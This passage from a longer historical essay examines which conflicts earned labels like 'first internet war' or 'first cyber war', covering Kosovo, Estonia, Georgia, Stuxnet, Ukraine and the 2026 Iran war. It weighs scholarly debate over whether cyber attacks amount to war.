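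The combatants' governments also went online. *Serbian Information Operations During Operation Allied Force* (Larsen 2000), a study by a US Air Force officer, counted ten English-language Serbian sites within two weeks, most of them official. Britain's Foreign Office opened a site in Serbian and invited people in Kosovo to email evidence of atrocities.

*Media Interaction in the Kosovo Conflict March-June 1999* (Badsey, 2000) describes how quickly a false claim could now spread. A BBC telephone poll after the first day of bombing found twice as many callers against it as for it. Yugoslavia's state news agency put the result on its website as proof that two-thirds of the British public opposed NATO, and four days later a Yugoslav diplomat repeated the claim on BBC television. Proper polls showed about 60 per cent in favour.

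Reading someone's words on a screen could also be more persuasive than seeing him speak. Arkan, a Serbian paramilitary leader, answered questions in an online chat for the American news site MSNBC. Larsen quotes a woman in Florida who had switched off the television when he was on because he sounded "a bit over the edge", but who became furious with her own government after reading his typed replies.

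The people who suffered most were largely absent from the internet. According to Satjukow, Yugoslav forces and Serbian paramilitaries killed about 7,000 Albanian civilians, and NATO killed 758 Yugoslav citizens. More than 800,000 people fled Kosovo, and most of them had no computer or telephone line. On 27 March a wedding photographer in the Kosovan town of Djakovica filmed Serbian forces killing Albanians. The tape took three weeks to reach the BBC in Albania. NATO's press officers said they could not get a story into the news without pictures.

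### Who was online

Estimates of how many people in Yugoslavia used the internet differ, partly because they count different things. Denning's *Activism, Hacktivism, and Cyberterrorism* (1999) cites the highest estimate, from the Washington Post.

| What the estimate counts | Number | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavs who had ever used the internet, mid-1998 | 0.5% of 9.8 million, or about 49,000 | Stanojevic |
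| Serbian users before the bombing | 15,000 | Satjukow |
| Serbian users once it had begun | 55,000 | Satjukow |
| Serbs with access, spring 1999 | 50,000, of whom 1,000 were in Kosovo | Badsey |
| Connections in Belgrade, April 1999 | 100,000 | Denning |

Even the highest figure is only one connection for every fifteen people in the capital. State television reached about 8 million viewers.

Americans were much better connected. Polls by the Pew Research Center, reported by PBS (2000), found that 20 per cent of them regularly got news online in 1998 and 33 per cent in 2000, while 57 and 51 per cent regularly watched broadcast television news. CNN's websites had a record 154 million page views in the week the bombing began, but most people still followed the war on television, so Kosovo was not an internet war in the sense that Vietnam was a television war.

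### Pings and defaced pages

On 31 March NATO announced that "cyberterrorists" in Serbia had made its web server "virtually inoperable", Nextgov's *Serbia launches cyberattack on NATO* (1999) reported. The attackers filled the line to the server with pings, small messages used to check whether a computer is connected. This was a denial-of-service attack, which blocks access to a site without breaking into it.

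NATO's webmaster, Chris Scheurweghs, gave a calmer account in Computerworld's *NATO web site holds off cyberattacks*. He said the pings had slowed the site for a few hours on 30 March, until his staff blocked all requests except those for web pages and mail. NATO kept its classified networks separate. The disruption may have been worse than he suggested, because CBS News' *Belgrade's Cyber-Assault* (1999) reported that visitors could not log on for several days. NATO's spokesman also complained that one person was sending 2,000 emails a day. A year later, Larsen's study reported these as more than 2,000 "virus-laden" emails a day.

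Nobody showed that Milosevic's government had organised any of this. People elsewhere joined in, including a Californian who bombarded a Yugoslav government site with emails until his internet provider cut him off. After American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, hackers put pictures of the three journalists killed there on the US Interior Department's website. Some reported attacks may not have happened. According to Tech Monitor, Russian online newspapers credited Russian hackers when the White House site went down for a day, while the White House blamed faulty hardware.

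In *Who Won the Balkans Cyberwar* (2002), Frank Cilluffo, an expert on information warfare, compared defacing and jamming websites to spraying graffiti. The comparison fits the evidence, although the attacks did make NATO spend more on computer security, and the Pentagon forbade its staff to visit Serbian websites.

Email also had a more directly military use. Larsen says spotters outside air bases in Italy and elsewhere emailed a Serbian website the type, number and tail markings of aircraft as they took off, which helped warn Yugoslavia's air defences. But telephone calls would have worked nearly as well, and those defences shot down only two piloted aircraft in 78 days.

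### Why Milosevic withdrew

Both sides seem to have thought television mattered more than the internet. On 23 April NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade, killing civilian employees, but it deliberately spared internet providers. The US State Department's spokesman said open access would help Serbs learn about the atrocities in Kosovo. Milosevic also left the internet open. Satjukow quotes an opposition politician who thought the government considered the online audience too small to matter.

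NATO mostly did not get what it had hoped for. Denning cites Serbs who could read Western news sites but either did not believe them or did not bother to look. They could see the bombs for themselves, and had heard little about the killing of Albanians.

Larsen makes the strongest case that information affected the war. He argues that Serbia beat NATO in the information war and so prolonged the fighting, because pictures of dead civilians led the alliance to approve targets more slowly and President Clinton to stop the use of cluster bombs. This is plausible, but people saw the pictures mainly on television. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, first learned from CNN pictures that a convoy of Albanian refugees had been bombed on 14 April. A few hours later he was still suggesting that Yugoslav aircraft were responsible, although American aircraft had bombed it. American approval of the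 war fell from 62 to 53 per cent in about a month, according to the Pew Research Center (1999), but NATO kept bombing.

Milosevic accepted NATO's main demands in early June. The internet cannot explain the timing, since people had used it heavily from the first week and he held out for ten weeks. Other things had changed by then. In May NATO had begun to hit the power grid. Russia, his most important friend, now backed the terms, and its envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin helped the Finnish president present them in Belgrade. NATO governments were also talking more openly about an invasion. The terms were a little easier than before, because the United Nations would run Kosovo and NATO troops would have no right to move through the rest of Yugoslavia. Historians disagree about how much each of these changes counted, and they came too close together for their effects to be separated cleanly. If Larsen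 is right that Serbia won the contest over information, its defeat is good evidence that the contest did not decide the war.

Satjukow argues that Serbia's online activists had an effect later, when they helped to build the movement that overthrew Milosevic in October 2000. Milosevic had just lost an election and refused to accept the result, so the internet was at most one of several causes of his fall.

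Tony Blair's press secretary went to Brussels in April to strengthen NATO's understaffed press office. Larsen recommended that in future wars the United States attack the enemy's propaganda machinery early and plan its own information campaign before the fighting begins.

### From YouTube to TikTok

YouTube launched in 2005, and by 2006 journalists were calling Iraq the "YouTube war". American soldiers posted clips of firefights, often set to music, and insurgents circulated films of their attacks on American vehicles. Unlike the reporters embedded with military units during the invasion, the soldiers were filming for themselves.

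In May 2007 the Pentagon blocked YouTube, MySpace and eleven other sites on its computers. It said the main reason was to save network capacity. Soldiers could still use the sites over commercial connections, and the American command in Iraq kept the YouTube channel it had opened two months earlier. The block affected sites where the Pentagon's own troops were publishing, unlike the 1999 ban on an enemy's websites. The Pentagon relaxed its rules in 2010.

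Syria came next. The newsletter that described a social media war in Mexico also quotes the US Institute of Peace, which called the Syrian conflict "the most socially mediated civil conflict in history". The government kept most foreign reporters out, so much of the footage the world saw was filmed by Syrians. Investigators used the videos as evidence, but other governments responded differently to similar footage. Footage of a poison gas attack near Damascus in August 2013 led to American threats and then a deal to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Similar footage from the same area in 2018 led to American, British and French air strikes. The Syrian government stayed in power until December 2024.

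Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and by 5 March the New Yorker had called the conflict the world's "first TikTok war", as The New York Times' *TikTok Ukraine War Videos Raise Questions About Spread of Misinformation* (2022) noted. TikTok is a Chinese-owned app for short videos. The newspaper found that users had uploaded hundreds of thousands of videos about the war in a week, some of them made from older material. Media Manipulation Casebook's *TikTok, the War on Ukraine, and 10 Features That Make the App* (2022) counted 26.8 billion views of videos tagged "#ukraine" by 9 March.

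Those numbers suggest wide use, but they measure activity rather than influence. EA WorldView judged it impossible to know whether the videos were affecting policy directly, though it thought they kept the public interested. The White House took the videos seriously enough to brief thirty TikTok personalities on a video call. The war could be called the first TikTok war but not the first social media war, since WIRED's *TikTok Was Designed for War* lists the Arab Spring, Syria and the fall of Kabul as earlier ones. Even the TikTok claim is doubtful, because the app had carried many clips of the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021.

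Kaitlyn Tiffany argued against the TikTok label in an essay of 10 March, and Nieman Lab quoted her comment there about the old story of people dying for no reason. She sees the label as comforting as well as exciting, because it draws attention to the app, which is new, and away from the shelling of cities, which is not. Her claim about why people use the label is hard to prove, and it leaves open whether the technology changed something.

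### Phones in Ukraine

Matthew Ford and Andrew Hoskins argue in their book *Radical War* (2022) that smartphones have changed the fighting as well as the audience, and that war is now mainly about managing attention. Timcke (2022), in *Book Review*, sets out their case. For about 150 years, they say, newspapers and later television showed Western audiences wars as distant events with a common story. Smartphones ended that, since each user now sees a different selection of images, often out of order. Phones also record where people are and whom they know, and armies can search these records for targets.

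Timcke agrees with much of this and thinks the war in Ukraine, which began after they had written the book, supports it. But he objects to their claim that the smartphone is "replacing the rifle" as the weapon of choice for people taking part in war. Russia's army has also spent years fighting for territory in Ukraine, which counts against the idea that conquest has become secondary.

*The War Feed* (Hoskins and Shchelin, 2022) focuses on Telegram rather than TikTok. Telegram is a messaging app that lets anyone run a public channel, and more than 70 per cent of Ukrainians used it, compared with a quarter of Russians. Volunteers raised money there for drones and rifles, and one pro-Russian channel with 1.1 million subscribers published coordinates for air strikes. Ukraine's interior ministry ran a channel showing photographs and videos of captured and dead Russian soldiers, partly to demoralise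 Russians. Hoskins and Shchelin think the channel instead convinced many Russians that propaganda about Ukrainian hatred was partly true, though they offer no polling to support this. They reject the name "social media war" because people using different channels were hardly watching the same war.

There is good evidence that phones affected the fighting in places. Ukrainians sent their government hundreds of thousands of reports of Russian positions through a Telegram chatbot, as the spotters in Italy had done by email on a much smaller scale. After a Ukrainian strike killed scores of Russian soldiers in their quarters at Makiivka on New Year's Day 2023, Russia's defence ministry blamed the men for using their phones. Russian military bloggers criticised that excuse, which suited the commanders who had crowded the men into one building, but phones do reveal where their owners are.

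In 1999 Merrill Brown, the editor in chief of MSNBC's website, told Lasica that the internet had shattered the conventions of war coverage. That was premature for Kosovo, but it became true over the next fifteen years as phones acquired good cameras, mobile networks became fast enough for video, and a few companies built sites with huge audiences. A witness like the photographer in Djakovica no longer needs three weeks to get his film out. Doubts about such reports have grown along with their number. Arthur reported in *Do you read me, comrade?* that Duncan Furey of the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, which published accounts from the region, was already warning in 1999 that a lot of what arrived online was untraceable.

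Brown also said that the authorities could not contain the information. Milosevic had left the internet open when few Serbs used it. By 2022 most Russians were online, and within two weeks of the invasion their government had blocked Facebook and Twitter and made it a crime to spread "false" information about the army. Many Russians got around the blocks, and Telegram stayed open, but the Kremlin kept enough control to continue the war.

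## Estonia and the first cyber war

During the Kosovo war, people jammed and defaced websites, and at least one expert considered this no worse than graffiti. Eight years later, attackers used similar methods against Estonia on a larger scale, and newspapers called it the first cyber war. The term "cyber war" was already in use, and the two researchers who made it famous had used it to mean something else.

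### What "cyberwar" first meant

In *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993), John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who were studying how computers and networks might change armed conflict, defined cyberwar as "conducting, and preparing to conduct, military operations according to information-related principles". They compared it to a chess game in which one player sees the whole board and the other sees only his own pieces, so the first can win even if he starts with fewer. Their model was the thirteenth-century Mongol army, which was nearly always outnumbered but used fast riders to keep its scattered commanders in daily contact. Cyberwar in this sense did not need computers, and they said an army might wage it with low technology.

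Hacking was a small part of cyberwar as John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt described it in their 1993 paper "Cyberwar Is Coming!" They listed breaking into an enemy's information systems as one of many techniques, along with jamming and deception. They also included infiltrating computer networks in "netwar", a term they later applied to the Zapatista uprising in Mexico. They admitted that cyberwar was still too speculative to define precisely, but thought it might be to the twenty-first century what blitzkrieg had been to the twentieth.

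Ronfeldt (2012), in *Cyber war isn't the same as cyberwar*, recalled that he had wanted to prevent the later confusion over the term. One draft of the 1993 paper included a paragraph that used "cyberwar" for the paper's military concept and "cyber war", in two words, for aggressive hacking. A reviewer or editor objected that people listening to a briefing would keep asking which one the speaker meant, so he and his co-author dropped the paragraph. He doubted that anyone would have respected the distinction anyway.

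Arquilla's *The Three Faces of Cyberwar* gives the American campaign in Afghanistan in late 2001 as the best example of the original idea. Eleven Special Forces teams, a few hundred soldiers in all, shared information through a web page, called in aircraft and fought beside the Northern Alliance, an Afghan militia coalition that the Taliban greatly outnumbered. The Taliban government fell within weeks. The campaign fits the definition well, but it is less clear that information won it. Stephen Biddle, who had earlier studied the Gulf War, found that some al-Qaeda fighters in prepared positions survived the bombing, and that the Americans' Afghan allies still had to take the ground from them.

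The Gulf War of 1991 was also called the first cyberwar. The Berggruen Institute's *The cyber age demands a new understanding of war* describes a conference talk that used the label to mean a "televisually linked and strategically gamed form of violence". Hardly anyone adopted this meaning, and by 2007 most people who heard the word "cyberwar" thought of hackers.

### The statue and the floods

In 1947 the Soviet authorities erected a two-metre bronze soldier in the centre of Tallinn, Estonia's capital, to commemorate their victory over Nazi Germany. About a quarter of Estonia's 1.3 million people were ethnic Russians, and some of them laid flowers at the statue every year. Many Estonians saw it as a reminder of Soviet rule. In the spring of 2007 the government decided to move the statue and the war graves beside it to a military cemetery. When workers fenced off the site on 26 April, a protest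 turned into two nights of rioting and looting. One person died, about a hundred were injured, and the police arrested 1,300.

The online attacks began late on 27 April. At first they came mostly from people at home. Russian-language forums published a ping command that anyone with Windows could type in, and later a small file that ran it automatically. When thousands of people ran it at an agreed hour, the pings crowded out genuine visitors, as pings had on NATO's web server in 1999. The head of Estonia's computer emergency response team called this stage "cyber riots", and his staff dealt with it fairly easily.

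From 30 April the attackers also used botnets, networks of infected computers that someone controls without the owners' knowledge. Criminals rent them out, and people on the forums discussed how to pay for them. A botnet is harder to stop than a crowd of volunteers because its requests come from many countries at once and look much like ordinary traffic. Some attacks targeted the domain name servers, which translate website names into the numerical addresses computers use. If those servers fail, visitors cannot find a site even if it is working.

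The attacks were worst around 9 May, when Russia celebrates the Soviet victory of 1945. Traffic jumped at 11 p.m. Estonian time on 8 May, which was midnight in Moscow. It stopped abruptly at the end of 10 May, which is consistent with somebody having hired the machines for a fixed period. Up to 58 websites were down at once. Hansapank, the largest bank, lost its online service for about an hour and a half on 9 May and two hours on 10 May. The second-largest bank's website was down for about an hour and a half on 15 May. Callers were also briefly unable to reach the emergency number, 112.

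These interruptions mattered more in Estonia than they would have elsewhere, because Estonians carried out 95 per cent of their banking operations electronically. But the state's vital databases kept working, and nobody attacked the systems that ran power and transport. The defenders added capacity and blocked much of the traffic from abroad. By 15 May they could absorb a twelve-hour attack on government sites from about 85,000 hijacked computers. But the blocking also meant that foreigners could not read the government's account of events while the Russian media were publishing theirs.

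### A first war, or a third one

The label was in use by 23 May, when Legalbrief's *Web sites buried in world's first cyber-war* (2007) repeated an Estonian claim that at least a million computers had taken part in the attacks. That was more than ten times the number in the botnet of 15 May. Other botnets and volunteers may account for some of the difference, but nobody published a count that supports a million. In August, *Estonia* (2007), a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, discussed what people were by then calling the first "Internet War", although journalists had given Kosovo that name in 1999.

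Ene Ergma, the speaker of Estonia's parliament and a physicist by training, made the most extreme comparison. She told WIRED that she saw the same thing in a nuclear explosion and in what had happened in Estonia that May, because cyberwar, like radiation, can destroy everything without making people bleed. But the attacks destroyed very little, and the one death and most of the visible damage came from the street riots. Ergma was speaking for a small country that wanted its allies to take the threat seriously. Its defence minister had just pointed out that NATO did not regard cyber attacks as military action.

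Other Estonians were more careful. In *President Ilves's speech*, given at a conference in Tallinn two and a half years later, Ilves said that the attacks had not been very complex technically, but that they and later ones elsewhere had helped put the subject on the international agenda. Estonian World's *Tallinn Manual* calls the attacks the world's first cyber war by wide agreement, but says in the next paragraph that only their size and length were novel. This is the wide-use claim again, and it is the best one available, because Estonia was the first country to face a sustained campaign against its government, banks and news media together.

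### Who did it

Estonian officials first blamed the Russian government, and Russia has always denied supporting the attacks, according to *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)*, a summary by CCDCOE, the cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Ottis, who ran a cyber defence section in the Estonian forces at the time, made the case for state involvement in *Analysis of the 2007 Cyber Attacks against Estonia* (2008). The attacks lasted 22 days, they coincided with political and economic pressure from Russia, and the malicious traffic carried political messages. He found some direct and many indirect signs of state support, but did not name an organisation. The IT Law Wiki reports that other analysts found no connection with the Russian government.

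Russia refused Estonia's request for legal help with the criminal investigation. In January 2008 an Estonian court fined a 20-year-old local man who had attacked a government website from his home computer. He was the only person convicted up to that point.

In March 2009 a member of Russia's parliament, Sergei Markov, said that one of his assistants had carried out the attacks. Sachs (2009), in *Behind the Estonia Cyber Attacks*, sent security specialists a report of the admission and asked whether anyone could confirm it, since he had no other evidence. An activist from Nashi, a youth movement loyal to the Kremlin, then told the Financial Times that he and friends had taken part. These men had reasons to boast, and the forum posts show that many people joined in without orders. The most likely account is that enthusiasts carried out much of the campaign, somebody paid for the botnets, and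 the Russian state at least tolerated the attacks, though nobody has shown that it ordered them.

The label is also disputed on legal grounds. Eneken Tikk, the head of the legal branch at the Tallinn centre, said the world had not yet seen a true cyberwar, as Gross reported for IDG News. By her definition, a cyberwar would have to cause the same kind of destruction as military force and justify a military response. Estonia's own specialists therefore rejected the label that had made their country famous, but it is still in use. NATO StratCom COE's *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia* says the attacks are widely regarded as the first major act of cyber warfare.

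### Georgia, 2008

Hackers attacked Georgian websites in August 2008 while Georgia was fighting a five-day war with Russia over the breakaway region of South Ossetia. An American diplomatic cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, records an earlier, mild flood of traffic against the Georgian president's website on 21 July. Once the fighting started, attackers blocked or defaced the sites of the president, the foreign ministry, news organisations and banks. The president's site moved to a host in the United States, and the foreign ministry published on a blog. Georgia's central bank told banks to suspend electronic services for more than a week.

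Estonia sent two specialists to help Georgia for about ten days. The cyberattacks made it harder for Georgia to give its side of the war abroad in the first days, but fewer than one Georgian in ten used the internet. Russia won because it sent far more troops and aircraft than Georgia could resist. Without the hackers, the war would have lasted about as long and ended the same way. The timing of the attacks suggests that somebody told the attackers about the invasion beforehand. The US Cyber Consequences Unit, a private American research group, concluded that civilians carried out the attacks and that some probably knew of the invasion in advance.

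### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers found in June 2010, was a different kind of attack. It targeted the plant at Natanz where Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall tubes that spin very fast to separate one form of uranium from another. The plant's control system was not connected to the internet, so the worm probably got in on a USB stick. It copied itself from machine to machine but did no harm until it found a particular set of Siemens controllers driving motors at the speeds Iran's centrifuges used.

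Stuxnet changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges, which normally ran at 1,064 turns a second. It raised this to 1,410 for 15 minutes, waited nearly four weeks, then slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes before returning them to normal. The stress could crack the tubes, while the long gaps and false readings made the breakages look like bad manufacturing. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that follows Iran's nuclear programme, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm.

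Stuxnet was the first known case of code destroying a large amount of industrial equipment, which makes it a much stronger candidate for a "first" label than the attacks on Estonia. Its effect on Iran's nuclear programme was modest. Some of the 1,000 centrifuges would have broken anyway because their design was unreliable, and Iran's output of enriched uranium rose during 2010. Arquilla writes that the worm only delayed the programme and raised its costs, and that Iran later had at least twice as many centrifuges as before.

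The best alternative to the worm was an air strike. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and damaged it far more than the worm had. They also fought a twelve-day war with Iran.

### Rid against the word "war"

In a 2012 article, "Cyber War Will Not Take Place", Thomas Rid, a political scientist then at King's College London, argued that none of these cases was war. He drew three conditions from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who called war an act of force to compel an enemy to do one's will. An act of war must be at least potentially lethal, it must be instrumental, meaning a way to make the enemy do something, and it must be political, which for Rid meant that the side responsible must eventually be identifiable.

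Rid argued that the floods of traffic in Estonia put no lives at risk and that nobody used them to make a demand. The attacks in Georgia accompanied a conflict that would have been a war without them. Stuxnet broke machines, but in secret. The evidence was very thin for the most violent alleged case, a Siberian gas pipeline that the CIA supposedly blew up in 1982 with sabotaged software. Rid classed such operations as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are older than computers and which states have long carried out without going to war. He thought no cyber attack had met all three of his conditions for war and that none was likely to.

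John Stone, from the same department as Rid, replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013) that Rid had confused force, violence and killing. Clausewitz's definition of war requires force, which can break things without hurting anyone. In 1943 American bombers twice attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, killing 203 people on the ground in the first raid and 276 in the second, but the deaths were incidental to the aim of stopping the factories. Stone argued that if war required killing, such raids would count as sabotage, as would much of Western warfare since, which has tried to destroy equipment in order to spare lives.

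This example does not support Stone's argument. Rid requires only that an act be potentially lethal, and the raids killed nearly 500 people on the ground, while the Americans lost so many bomber crews that they stopped going. Stone is more persuasive when he points out that Clausewitz never required an attacker to admit responsibility, and that a government might use hidden force to pursue a hidden aim. He also argues that a cyber attack takes little effort, and that a few keystrokes can set off a great deal of violence just as a slim dagger turns a gentle push into a deep wound.

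Rid argues in *More Attacks Less Violence* (2013) that computer code cannot hurt a human body directly. It can only hurt people through a computer-controlled machine, which an attacker must first find and turn into a weapon. In his book of the same year, he added that cyber attacks may make conflict less violent, because a state can now sabotage a plant that it would once have had to bomb. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz fit this argument for about fifteen years after the Stuxnet worm sabotaged it, but Israel and the United States bombed the plant in 2025.

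Arquilla replied to Rid in Foreign Policy magazine. According to Boing Boing's *What cyberwar is, and is not* (2012), he said that the concept he and Ronfeldt had developed was now a reality on the battlefield, but dismissed as hype the idea that a state could win by covertly attacking an enemy's infrastructure at home. Yet Ronfeldt quotes him as worrying, in the same exchange, that small attacks like those on Estonia and Natanz "might eventually scale up". Ronfeldt thought the two men were largely arguing about different things, because Rid meant hacking and Arquilla mostly meant a way of organising armies. Ronfeldt did not accept Georgia as an example of Arquilla's kind of cyberwar, because it was a conventional invasion with some hacking attached.

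Other scholars moved away from the definition. In a letter to the journal International Security, Jon Lindsay contrasts the views of Lucas Kello and Erik Gartzke. Kello thinks Clausewitz's framework hides the danger because code widens the range of harm between war and peace, while Gartzke thinks cyberwar has limited political use. Gartzke's view is more useful for judging a "first war" label because it concerns what an attack achieves.

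### What governments built

Planning for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn began before the 2007 attacks, although many accounts say NATO created the centre because of them. Estonia proposed the centre in 2004, the year it joined NATO, and the alliance's transformation command approved the concept in 2006. When the attacks began, the centre already had an activation team inside an Estonian military training establishment, and by 30 April 2007 the team was writing summaries of events. Seven countries signed the founding agreement in May 2008, and NATO accredited the centre that October. The attacks probably brought it members, money and attention sooner than it would otherwise have had them.

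The attacks had a clearer effect on NATO's policy. The alliance had put cyber defence on its agenda in 2002, partly because of its experience during the Kosovo war. After Estonia was attacked, NATO staff reviewed the members' defences, and the alliance adopted its first cyber defence policy in January 2008. In 2014 its leaders agreed that a cyber attack could trigger Article 5, the promise that members will treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but they have never set a threshold for this.

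The United States had its own reasons for forming Cyber Command, the military headquarters that runs its cyber operations, and the attacks on Estonia were at most a supporting argument. The Pentagon had set up a joint task force to defend its networks in 1998, after an exercise and a series of real break-ins showed how exposed they were. In 2008 it found that a worm from an infected USB stick had entered its classified networks. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, later called the clean-up a turning point. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, ordered the new command in June 2009, and it began work in May 2010.

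The Tallinn Manual is the work that the Estonian case influenced most. By 2008, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn had begun to study how international law applied to cyber attacks. It then invited a group of legal experts, led by Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, to write the law down. They published 95 rules in 2013 and a longer edition in 2017. The rules are not legally binding, but government lawyers use them.

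The experts partly agreed with Stone. They held that an operation is a use of force if it injures people or destroys objects, so breaking things is enough. They regarded Stuxnet as a use of force, and some thought it amounted to an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to defend itself. But in their book, the best known to come out of the "first cyber war", they concluded that the attacks on Estonia never reached the level of armed conflict. They also found that the law of war had applied in Georgia because a conventional war was going on there.

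### Ukraine, 2015–2023

Most of the later evidence comes from Ukraine, where Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed revolt in the east. On 23 December 2015 hackers cut the power in parts of western and central Ukraine. According to American investigators who visited, the hackers attacked three regional electricity companies within half an hour of one another. They had stolen passwords months earlier by sending staff infected documents. During the attack they took over the operators' screens, opened the circuit breakers, wiped computers to slow the repairs, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the fault. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand.

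The table sets these power cuts beside two later attacks and the one on Estonia's largest bank.

| Attack | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, May 2007 | Online service of the largest bank | About 3½ hours over two days |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Electricity for about 225,000 customers | One to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Electricity for part of the city | About an hour |
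| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Ukraine's largest mobile network, with about 24 million customers | Two days or more |

The United States later charged officers of Russia's military intelligence service over the power cuts, which met Rid's condition on authorship. The cuts show that code can leave many people without electricity, but also why an army might prefer other means. From October 2022 Russia attacked the same grid with missiles and drones and left millions of Ukrainians without power, sometimes for days, because a destroyed transformer takes months to replace, while an open breaker takes minutes to close.

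NotPetya was the most costly attack. On 27 June 2017 hackers hid it in an update of a Ukrainian accounting program that most firms there used to file taxes. It spread by itself through company networks and scrambled their files. It looked like an extortion scheme, but no payment could have recovered the files. It soon spread beyond Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers, and the American government put total damage at about $10 billion. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military.

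The dispute over whether the NotPetya cyber attack was an act of war reached the courts through an insurance claim. The drug company Merck claimed on its insurance, and its insurers refused because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". Courts in New Jersey ruled for Merck, holding that the exclusion concerned military action and did not cover a cyber attack on an accounting program. The Lloyd's of London insurance market then required its members to exclude state-backed cyber attacks explicitly. NotPetya did not change the course of the fighting in eastern Ukraine, and it also hit firms in Russia.

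The cyberattack best timed to help an army came on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hackers entered the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat, and sent its customers' modems a command that erased part of their memory. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working, and a German wind-turbine maker lost remote contact with 5,800 turbines. Ukraine's army used the service, and Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first called the attack a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later said the army relied mainly on landlines and had satellite links as a backup. Even this well-prepared attack seems to have done Ukraine little harm on the ground, and the Russian advance on Kyiv failed.

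### Microsoft against Bateman

Microsoft, which was helping to defend Ukrainian networks, published two reports in the spring and summer of 2022 that presented the cyber campaign as an important part of the invasion. Its analysts counted more than 237 Russian operations against Ukraine in the first weeks, nearly 40 of them destructive. They said the cyber attacks often coincided with military ones in time or place. On 1 March, for example, Russian missiles struck Kyiv's television tower and Russian hackers attacked a broadcaster.

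Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, concluded in a December 2022 study of these claims that Russia's destructive cyber attacks had added almost nothing to its military effort, with the possible exception of the one on Viasat. He also concluded that Microsoft had overstated the evidence that Russia coordinated its cyber attacks with military strikes. Russia was firing at many Ukrainian cities every day while its hackers were attacking many organisations, so some of the attacks would have coincided by chance. The number of destructive cyber attacks also fell sharply after the first weeks. Russia had used up access that took a long time to prepare and could not be replaced as quickly as shells. Bateman thought the hackers had been more useful as spies, though he found little sign that Russia's army had made good use of what they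 learned.

Bateman's account fits the record better. Microsoft could see more of the networks, but it also sells protection for them, and its second report credited much of Ukraine's success to the kind of defences it provides. It is hard to judge between the two accounts because good defence and weak attack look alike from outside. Ukraine had been under attack for eight years, moved its government data abroad at the start of the invasion, and had help from several foreign companies and governments. A less prepared country might have suffered more.

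The December 2023 attack on Kyivstar partly counters Bateman, since hackers disabled an entire national network nearly two years into the war. Air-raid sirens also stopped working in some places. A Ukrainian security official said that the attackers had been inside the network for months and that the army's communications were not seriously affected. Customers switched to other networks, and the attack did not shift the front line.

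Rid's central claim has held up, since no state has fought a war, or forced another to give in, by cyber attack alone. His doubts about physical harm have held up less well. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a patient had died during a criminal attack on its blood-testing service the year before, and that a long wait for a test result was among the causes. The harm was indirect, as he said it would be.

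### The 2026 war with Iran

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, both sides had long been attacking each other's computers. During the twelve-day war of June 2025, a group that many analysts link to Israel had disrupted an Iranian state bank and destroyed about $90 million held by an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange.

Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, said that Iran had targeted American infrastructure with cyber attacks since the 2026 war began, but he did not connect it with a recent series of major technology failures, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Homeland Security chief*. His caution was sensible, since networks also fail for ordinary reasons and people in wartime are quick to blame the enemy. He also did not establish how much damage the attacks did by saying that Iran had targeted infrastructure.

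In June, after the two governments had reached a preliminary deal, *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted one official who called cyber operations "definitely part of warfare that keeps going". If the hacking goes on whether or not anyone is shooting, that fits Kello's idea of a region between war and peace. It also fits the view of Rid, who would say that states spied on and sabotaged one another in peacetime before computers existed. The war was still going on in November. Political Wire's *Iran's New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that experts, who had long ranked Iran below China, Russia and North Korea, now considered it more dangerous because it had become more aggressive. Aggression can make up for some lack of skill, especially against a poorly protected water plant or hospital.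 The experts' assessment does not show that the attacks have affected the fighting, and aircraft and missiles have done the great bulk of the war's destruction.

### Attackers that are not people

Every case so far has depended on people with scarce skills. The hackers who cut Ukraine's power in 2015 prepared for months, and Stuxnet needed specialists in centrifuges as well as programmers. The shortage of such people is one reason Russia could not keep up its early pace of cyberattacks in 2022. Software that could do their work would ease the shortage.

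The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has reported AI models breaking into simulated company networks without human help. Simulated networks are usually easier to attack than real ones because they often have no defenders responding to intrusions.

Such results are evidence about capabilities that no past war could have tested. If skilled intrusion becomes much easier, Bateman's finding that Russia ran out of prepared access may be a poor guide to the next war, and a state with Iran's cyber capability might attack as many targets as Russia did. Easier intrusion would not change how long the damage lasts. Ukraine's engineers restored power within hours because they could reach the breakers and close them by hand. Defenders can also use the same models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

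## Nagorno-Karabakh as the first drone war

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region of the South Caucasus. Armed drones film their strikes, and Azerbaijan's defence ministry released footage of them blowing up tanks, guns and lorries, and showed it on electronic billboards in the capital, Baku. Many people concluded that this was the first drone war. Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile expert quoted in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022), more precisely called it the first conflict in which unmanned aircraft had "overwhelmed a conventional ground force".

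### Earlier drone wars

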